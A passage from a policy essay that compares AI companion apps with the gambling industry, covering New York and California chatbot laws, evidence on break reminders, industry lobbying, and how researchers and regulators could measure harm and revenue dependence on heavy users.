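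A later owner could also reverse the change. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete, and that users could get around them. Voluntary gambling measures, too, last only as long as the company wants them to.

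Crisis responses are harder to assess because a model can respond well to a single alarming message but badly after hundreds of ordinary ones. By early 2026 OpenAI was using simulated long conversations about mental health to find problems in how ChatGPT responds to distress.

The charity Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026, two months after its launch. It found that the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). This finding and OpenAI's claim of more than 100 referrals in one case can both be true, because a chatbot may refer one person many times and fail to refer another.

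Most of these changes followed a lawsuit or complaints. They may still be sincere, but the timing suggests that outside pressure mattered. If it did, lawsuits may protect users even when they end in a settlement.

### Laws that require reminders

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires a companion to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

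California's law, SB 243, requires a similar notice only where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, according to a California Senate summary. Companies must also warn that companions may not be suitable for minors.

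Neither schedule would produce many reminders. The table shows how many a company would have to give in one day if it did the minimum and each new chat restarted the three-hour clock:

| One day's use | New York, any user: "not human" notices | California, known minor: break reminders |
|--|--|--|
| Two hours in one sitting | 1 | 0 |
| Six one-hour chats with gaps between them | 1 | 0 |
| Seven hours in one sitting | 3 | 2 |

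Active users of Character.AI averaged about two hours a day, so an average user would never see a reminder that appears after three hours. Someone who used the app in one-hour sessions from morning until late at night might not see one either.

SB 243 also requires companies to have a procedure to prevent chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Companies will have to report the number of referrals to the state each year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. That figure will show how often chatbots gave out a helpline number, but not whether anybody called it or whether the chatbot then stopped saying dangerous things.

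According to ZwillGen, people harmed by a violation of California's law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives the law more force than its reminders alone would. However, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) says it is unclear how effective a company's safeguards must be to comply.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) argue that this exception could exempt many companions, since people who design their own virtual partner plainly know that it is artificial. Rauh and colleagues doubt that a single warning is enough for an app built around frequent, intimate conversations.

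### Do the reminders work?

The New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues that people know they are talking to AI but begin to treat it like a person anyway. He says in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that a reminder "interrupts that process". This is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of the reminders that either state requires.

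Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, think the reminders may fail or even do harm. They set out their argument in an opinion paper in February 2026, so it is a reason to test the reminders rather than a test itself. They suggest two ways in which a reminder could backfire:

- **It may encourage people to confide.** Some users open up to a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, as the researchers told The Independent. Reminding them of this could deepen their attachment.
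- **It may hurt.** Somebody who is already isolated may feel worse when told that their companion is not a person, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

One experiment counts against the first of these. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that participants who believed a chatbot was human told it more about themselves and found it more supportive. If people confide more because they believe the listener is human, correcting that belief should make them more guarded.

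But the experiment compared people with different beliefs about what they were talking to. Companion users usually already know they are talking to an AI, so they learn nothing new from a reminder. Frei and Sparzynski also cite research in which people trusted a system more and disclosed more to it when they knew it was artificial, especially if they were socially anxious. The effect may therefore depend on the user, and the people who react worst could be those lawmakers most want to protect.

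Another reason to expect little effect is that users can respond emotionally to a machine while knowing what it is. Researchers have known this since 1966, when people attributed feelings to a simple program called ELIZA.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a different kind of notice on users of ChatGPT and Claude. For about a week, a browser extension used another AI model to check the chatbot's replies and showed warnings beside them. The researchers say their measures do not establish whether people changed their behaviour afterwards. The participants were Americans who already used chatbots and were paid to take part, and the study did not cover companion apps.

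The closest evidence on break reminders comes from phones. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) measured how long people used their phones during three successive weeks:

| Week | Average use |
|--|--|
| Before the notifications | 41 hours 27 minutes |
| With notifications showing how long they had used their apps | 38 hours 57 minutes |
| After the notifications stopped | 42 hours 27 minutes |

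Use fell by 6%, or about two and a half hours, and then returned to slightly above its original level. This suggests that the notifications worked only while people kept seeing them. There was no comparison group, however, so other differences between the weeks could have caused some of the change. Unlike ChatGPT's reminder, the notifications also contained personal information, so a general suggestion to take a break might do less. But somebody in an emotional conversation may be more ready to pause than somebody checking the weather.

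An AI companion company could test its reminders cheaply. In a state that doesn't require reminders, it could randomly assign adult users to get no reminder, the standard one, or one showing how many hours they had used the app, then compare the groups' total use over several months. It should also survey users about loneliness and report results for the most isolated separately, because a reminder that slightly helps the average user could still make those people feel worse.

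### Stronger duties, and who lobbied for them

Critics of reminders mostly want companies to take more responsibility. One proposal is a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose one to protect children, with safety tests before release and published results. It argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and that teenagers may move to less careful apps if only the large companies behave well.

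Product liability works mainly after someone has been injured, by making a company pay if its defective design was the cause. It can adapt to new products faster than legislation, as Gordon-Tapiero argues, but families must first suffer serious harm and then prove what caused it. The two approaches can work together, since published test results would give courts a record of what the company knew.

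Frei and Sparzynski support a stricter version called a duty of loyalty, under which companies would have to prevent harmful dependence as well as respond to emergencies. They also suggest limits on unpredictable rewards and on features that make a chatbot seem human. They would use bans only as a last resort, because a ban would also remove the benefits.

SB 243 contained similar ideas before lawmakers weakened it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. It also required reminders every three hours for all users, not just minors. Later amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits.

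California was considering a tougher bill at the same time. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companions to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, describes how the various groups lined up:

| Bill | Supporters | Opponents |
|--|--|--|
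| SB 243, earlier version | Child psychiatrists, Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight | TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) |
| SB 243, final version | CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, as an alternative to AB 1064 | TechNet and the American Innovators Network |
| AB 1064 | Common Sense Media, a paediatricians' group, the state's attorney general | TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress |

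CCIA, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet are technology trade groups, and TechNet's members include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. A trade group's position may not match every member's.

Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before it passed. In her letter *SB 243 Remove Support*, Haworth (2025) warned the bill's author that the amended bill could give parents and users "a false sense of protection". Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064, a tougher bill, saying it might unintentionally ban minors from using AI companions altogether.

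This episode supports the critics' argument about weak measures better than the opinion experiments do. Two industry groups backed a bill that relied partly on reminders over one that would have restricted the product, and the governor chose the weaker bill. But it is unclear whether Newsom would have signed the stronger bill, AB 1064, without that alternative. The industry was lobbying hard against AB 1064 anyway, and his stated objection was about children's access to AI, not users' responsibility for themselves. TechNet opposed both bills, which shows that parts of the industry did not consider even the amended SB 243 harmless.

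The weaker law did not prevent stronger ones for long. In September 2026 Newsom signed a set of bills to protect children online, including one that limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). California went from requiring reminders to limiting sessions in 11 months, while in Britain more than eight years passed between the launch of "When the Fun Stops, Stop" and the government's proposal for affordability checks.

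## What evidence would show that AI companion companies follow the gambling pattern

AI companion companies hold records that could settle much of the argument about whether they follow the gambling pattern. The pattern consists of three claims, about revenue, design and responsibility, and the table gives two tests for each:

| What to measure | Counts for the pattern | Counts against it | Who has the data |
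|--|--|--|--|
| Revenue and profit from each tenth of users over a year | The heaviest tenth bring in most of the profit | Profit peaks among moderate users | The company |
| Share of revenue from users who score as harmed | Far above their share of all users | Close to their share of all users | Nobody yet, because it needs a survey linked to accounts |
| Who gets notifications, offers and pleas to stay | The heaviest users, especially when they cut down | Everybody equally, or heavy users less | The company, though test accounts can show some of it |
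| What happened to experiments that cut heavy use and helped users | The company dropped the changes | The company kept them despite losing revenue | The company |
| Whether reminders work | The company promotes reminders it never tested, or hides poor results | The company publishes its trials and replaces reminders that fail | The company and any researchers it works with |
| Positions on new laws | The company backs user education and opposes any duty to change the product | The company supports design duties that would cost it money | Legislatures, lobbying registers and trade groups |

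### Two apps with the same heavy users

A company could find out how much it depends on heavy users by sorting its users into ten equal groups according to hours of use. It would then add up each group's revenue for a year from payments and advertising, and subtract the cost of computing. It should also show the top 1% separately, since a larger group's total can hide a few very large spenders.

These figures would still be weak evidence of harm, because heavy users dominate many harmless products too. Researchers also need to know how many of an app's heavy users come to harm.

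The two apps below are invented. Each has 100,000 paying users and earns $10 million a year. Within each group, harmed users spend as much as everybody else:

| | App A | App B |
|--|--|--|
| Share of revenue from the top 10% of spenders | 60% | 60% |
| Harmed users among the top 10% | 5% | 60% |
| Harmed users among the other 90% | 4% | 4% |
| Harmed users among all paying users | 4.1% | 9.6% |
| Revenue from harmed users | $0.46 million (4.6%) | $3.76 million (37.6%) |
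| Revenue lost if harmed users halved their spending | 2.3% | 18.8% |

Payment records alone would not distinguish App A from App B. Harmed users of App A spend about as much as the average customer, so the company could afford to help them cut down. Harmed users of App B spend about four times the average, and helping them would cost the company almost a fifth of its revenue.

Even App B may not have caused the harm, since it might attract people who were already struggling. Researchers could survey users when they join and again a year later, although some would have got worse even without the app.

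Researchers would also need a good questionnaire, because AI companions don't seem to have an accepted equivalent of the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). Nguyen and colleagues mention a scale, LLM-D12, that separates practical dependence on a chatbot from emotional dependence. But dependence is not the same as harm, so a new questionnaire should ask about lost sleep, missed work, debt and neglected friendships. Researchers would then have to check the scores against independent evidence, such as interviews with clinicians.

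### Whom the design targets

A company's logs can show which users received each notification, discount and farewell message. Suppose somebody cuts their use of an app from four hours a day to one, and the app responds with more notifications and a half-price offer. If this happened to most heavy users who cut down, it would be fairly good evidence that the company was working against their efforts.

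But many harmless businesses send offers to customers who stop buying. Heavy users may also get more notifications because they talk to more characters. Researchers should therefore compare people who have the same settings and a similar number of characters, and look for the rule companies use to choose who receives which offers and notifications. In gambling's VIP schemes, companies targeted customers explicitly by choosing the members.

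Outsiders can study some of this with test accounts. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test shows that outsiders can check a safeguard without the company's help. Imitating a heavy user is harder, because the account would have to chat for hours a day over several months. Even then, the test would show what the app sent but not why.

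Records of internal experiments would reveal more about the company's reasons. Suppose a company tested 20 changes that all made users feel better. Ten left hours of use unchanged, and the company kept eight of them. The other ten reduced hours among the heaviest users, and the company kept only one. That would suggest that the company put hours of use ahead of users' well-being. If it had kept eight from each group, that would count against the pattern.

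A single abandoned experiment is much weaker evidence. The change may have crashed people's phones, or the benefit may have been too small to justify the work. Researchers would need the full list of abandoned experiments, because the company and the lawyers suing it will each pick the cases that help their side. They should also ask what the company measured, because a company that never asks users how they feel will have no record of dropping a change that helped them.

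### Reminders and lobbying

A company that believes its break reminders reduce harm has good reason to test them and publish any favorable results. If it advertises them for years without a trial, it may care more about having reminders than about whether they work. But a small company may lack the staff to run a trial, and a large one may fear that families suing it will quote a poor result.

An outside research group can remove some of these difficulties. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the trial of messages on a mock gambling site, has published its work on gambling tools, website design and how well players understand odds. According to its *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis Report* (2026), these findings informed the British government's 2023 plan for gambling reform. A similar group studying AI companions could publish failures that a company might prefer not to disclose.

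Companies' positions on new laws are easier to observe but harder to interpret. In February 2023 the betting company Kindred Group told a committee of British MPs that its customers were using responsible gambling tools more and that its revenue from high-risk players had fallen. In the same submission, it called blanket affordability rules and online stake limits "a huge step backwards". An AI company that promoted reminders but opposed every design rule would resemble Kindred.

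Both positions can be sincere. Kindred said it wanted limits that varied with each customer's risk. Ambrose (2026) makes a comparable case about chatbots in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for an American technology think tank. The report favours parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms, and argues that age verification and blanket bans would be ineffective. A company could agree with all of this without thinking about its revenue.

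A company's response to a narrow rule would be a better test of its motives. A law that stopped characters from begging users to stay would leave companions available and require no age checks, so the usual objections to bans would not apply. If a company opposed even that law, it would be more likely that it did so because it expected to lose revenue.

### Which results would be convincing together

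The best evidence would be several of these results from the same company. All three claims would be true of a company that knew harmed users supplied a far larger share of its profit than their share of users, dropped changes that helped them because the changes reduced their use of the app, and told the public that harm came from how individuals used it. Good-faith safety advice would not explain the dropped changes, and having many satisfied heavy users would not explain the profit from harmed ones.

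A rough calculation shows why the combination matters:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × how many times likelier the result is if the company follows the pattern

Suppose somebody starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that a company follows the pattern, which is odds of 1 to 4. They learn that it backs education and opposes design duties, and consider this 1.5 times as likely from a company that follows the pattern as from one that does not. The chance rises only to 27%. They then learn that it depends on harmed users (three times as likely) and dropped helpful experiments (six times as likely):

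1/4 × 1.5 × 3 × 6 = 6.75

Odds of 6.75 to 1 equal a probability of about 87%. These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the test results are independent. They may not be, since carelessness could cause a company to fail several tests.

The comparison with gambling would look weak if harmed users brought in no more revenue per person than other users and the company kept changes that helped them even though those changes cost it money. The evidence could also be mixed, since a company might depend on revenue from harmed users and still protect them. Regulators would still have reason to watch that company, because a new owner might be less willing to give up the money.

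### How the gambling data came out

France has the most complete figures on how much gambling revenue comes from people likely to be harmed. Licensed companies send their online account data to the gambling regulator, the ANJ, which scores each player on 23 signs of risk. ANJ (2026) reports that in the second half of 2025 this method identified about 600,000 likely problem gamblers. They made up 8.7% of registered players and supplied 60% of revenue, or €1.2 billion. The companies identified only 89,000 problem gamblers in 2025, although that was almost three times as many as in 2024.

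The 60% partly reflects how the score works. It counts frequent deposits and heavy losses as signs of risk, so the people it identifies will tend to spend more than average. The regulator checked the scores against the Canadian questionnaire that the PGSI comes from, but says the method is not designed to measure the exact number of problem gamblers.

Kindred has published its own, far lower figures since 2021. It told the MPs that about 3% of its revenue came from high-risk players, and Kindred Group's *Kindred's Journey Towards Zero shows encouraging decline in high-risk revenue* gives 2.7% for the last quarter of 2024. Kindred may have had fewer harmed customers than its competitors, but it also decided who counted as high-risk.

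Kindred Group's *Kindred reports on revenue from harmful gambling in the second quarter 2023* states that a data handling error had made the figures for two quarters wrong, including the latest one the company had given to the MPs. If an AI company published a similar figure, outsiders would need to check both its definition of harm and its arithmetic.

For a British study commissioned by the charity GambleAware, researchers got account records from seven gambling companies by asking for them. They also surveyed 1,806 account holders at two of the companies. According to the University of Liverpool, people who had spent more were more likely to have gambling problems. Among those with the largest losses who had since cut down, 19% said they found it difficult, compared with 2% of people who had made a profit.

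Researchers should run a study of the same design on AI companions, but survey users sooner after the period covered by the records. The gambling survey took place in September 2021, more than two years after the period its records covered, so some people's gambling had probably changed.

Britain's Gambling Commission may soon be able to do more itself. It has been designing a pilot in which a few companies would send it detailed data every day, though it had not received any when it described the plan.

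### What outsiders can get from AI companies

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to answer questions about their AI companions: Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The orders are for a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, and they do not cover Replika or Talkie.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* asks for much of what the six tests require:

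- Monthly revenue and profit for each product, with revenue also split by source and by users' age.
- The time users spend per day and per month, at the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles.
- Features designed to make chats longer or more frequent, and any link the company has drawn between use and revenue.
- Safety measures the company considered or tested, including time limits and notices to users, with its reasons for rejecting any of them.
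- Research on harm or on the length of chats, including A/B tests.

Full answers to the order would help most with the tests of experiments and reminders. They would help less with revenue, because the order does not ask companies to break it down by how much users spend, or to link a person's payments to their hours or to any measure of harm. The 95th percentile also does not show how long the heaviest users spend on an app. At an app with ten million users, half a million are above it, and they could average six hours a day or sixteen.

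The FTC has not yet published any results. In June 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and data was arriving. He expected to release the report in 2027, which would be quick, since such studies usually take about five years. The commission will report confidential information only in aggregate or anonymously, so the public may learn that some companies dropped useful safety measures but not which ones. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes a separate investigation.

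Lawsuits are the best route to evidence of intent because they can force companies to hand over emails and experiments. But judges often let companies keep these confidential, and a settlement can end the process early. Bankruptcy filings are more open, but they are about whether a company can pay its debts. Character.AI had more than 200 parties to notify, according to Bot Mutiny, and they needed its total costs and revenue, not a breakdown by user. Bankruptcy can also put records at risk. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company said it would wind the platform down if it could not find a suitable buyer.

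A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about its revenue and risks, as MiniMax did. Investors could reasonably also ask what share of revenue comes from the top 1% of users. If it were half, a law limiting heavy use would threaten the company's profits.

European law gives researchers limited access to AI companion companies' data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI, Talkie and Xingye each have far fewer users than that, even worldwide. ChatGPT is much larger, but the law mainly concerns search engines and services that spread users' posts to the public, and it is unclear how far it applies to private conversations. Under European data protection law, people can also ask a company for a copy of their own data and then donate it to researchers.

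### Measuring harm without reading private chats

People tell companions things they may have told nobody else, so researchers should avoid reading chats where they can. The French regulator's method shows how much they can learn from account records alone. ANJ's *Algorithme d’identification des joueurs excessifs* (2026) sets out the formulas, which use six months of deposits, bets, limits and account changes. One of them looks for people chasing their losses, by giving points whenever somebody makes three deposits within 24 hours:

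points = 2 × (1 − hours between the first and third deposit ÷ 24)

Players get 1.8 points for making three deposits in two hours and 1 point for making three over 12 hours. Players also get points for repeatedly cancelling withdrawals, which suggests that they decided to stop and then changed their minds.

Another formula divides a player's losses by their average deposit, because the regulator doesn't know how rich each player is. Suppose that over six months the care worker deposits £15 at a time and loses £450, while the surgeon deposits £1,000 at a time and loses £6,000. The care worker scores 30 and the surgeon scores 6, although the care worker has lost much less money.

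AI companion companies have similar records. They could count how often people close the app and reopen it within minutes, delete their account and come back, or cancel a subscription and restart it the same night. They could also compare each person's current hours of use with their earlier hours. None of these signs proves harm. A nurse on night shifts, for example, may have good reasons to chat at 4 a.m. Researchers would have to check the signs against a questionnaire, as the French regulator did.

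The questionnaire could appear inside the app, with the user's consent. The company would link each score to the user's spending group and give researchers only totals, leaving out any group so small that someone in it could be identified. If 1,000 people in the top tenth of spenders answered, the margin of error for the share who were harmed would be about three percentage points. That assumes the people who answered resembled those who did not, which is doubtful. When researchers surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI for an earlier project, only 167 agreed to donate their chats. People may be more willing to answer a short questionnaire, but those doing worst may still refuse.

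Some harm shows up only in what people write, and software can look for it without a person reading every message. Nguyen and colleagues ran AI models on their own computers, so no chats went to an outside company. The models were reasonably good at detecting 12 of 14 signs of overreliance in at least one set-up, though too few users showed the rarer signs to be sure of those results. An AI companion company could run such a model on its own servers and release only the counts of each sign.

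Children need more protection, since many cannot give valid consent and may not want their parents to know what they have told a chatbot. A regulator with legal power to collect account records could study those records without names or messages. Researchers should also ensure that their data can't be sold. Brinsa reports that one bidder for Character.AI offered $10 million for a package that included users' chat histories, on condition that the records could be transferred without users being asked again.
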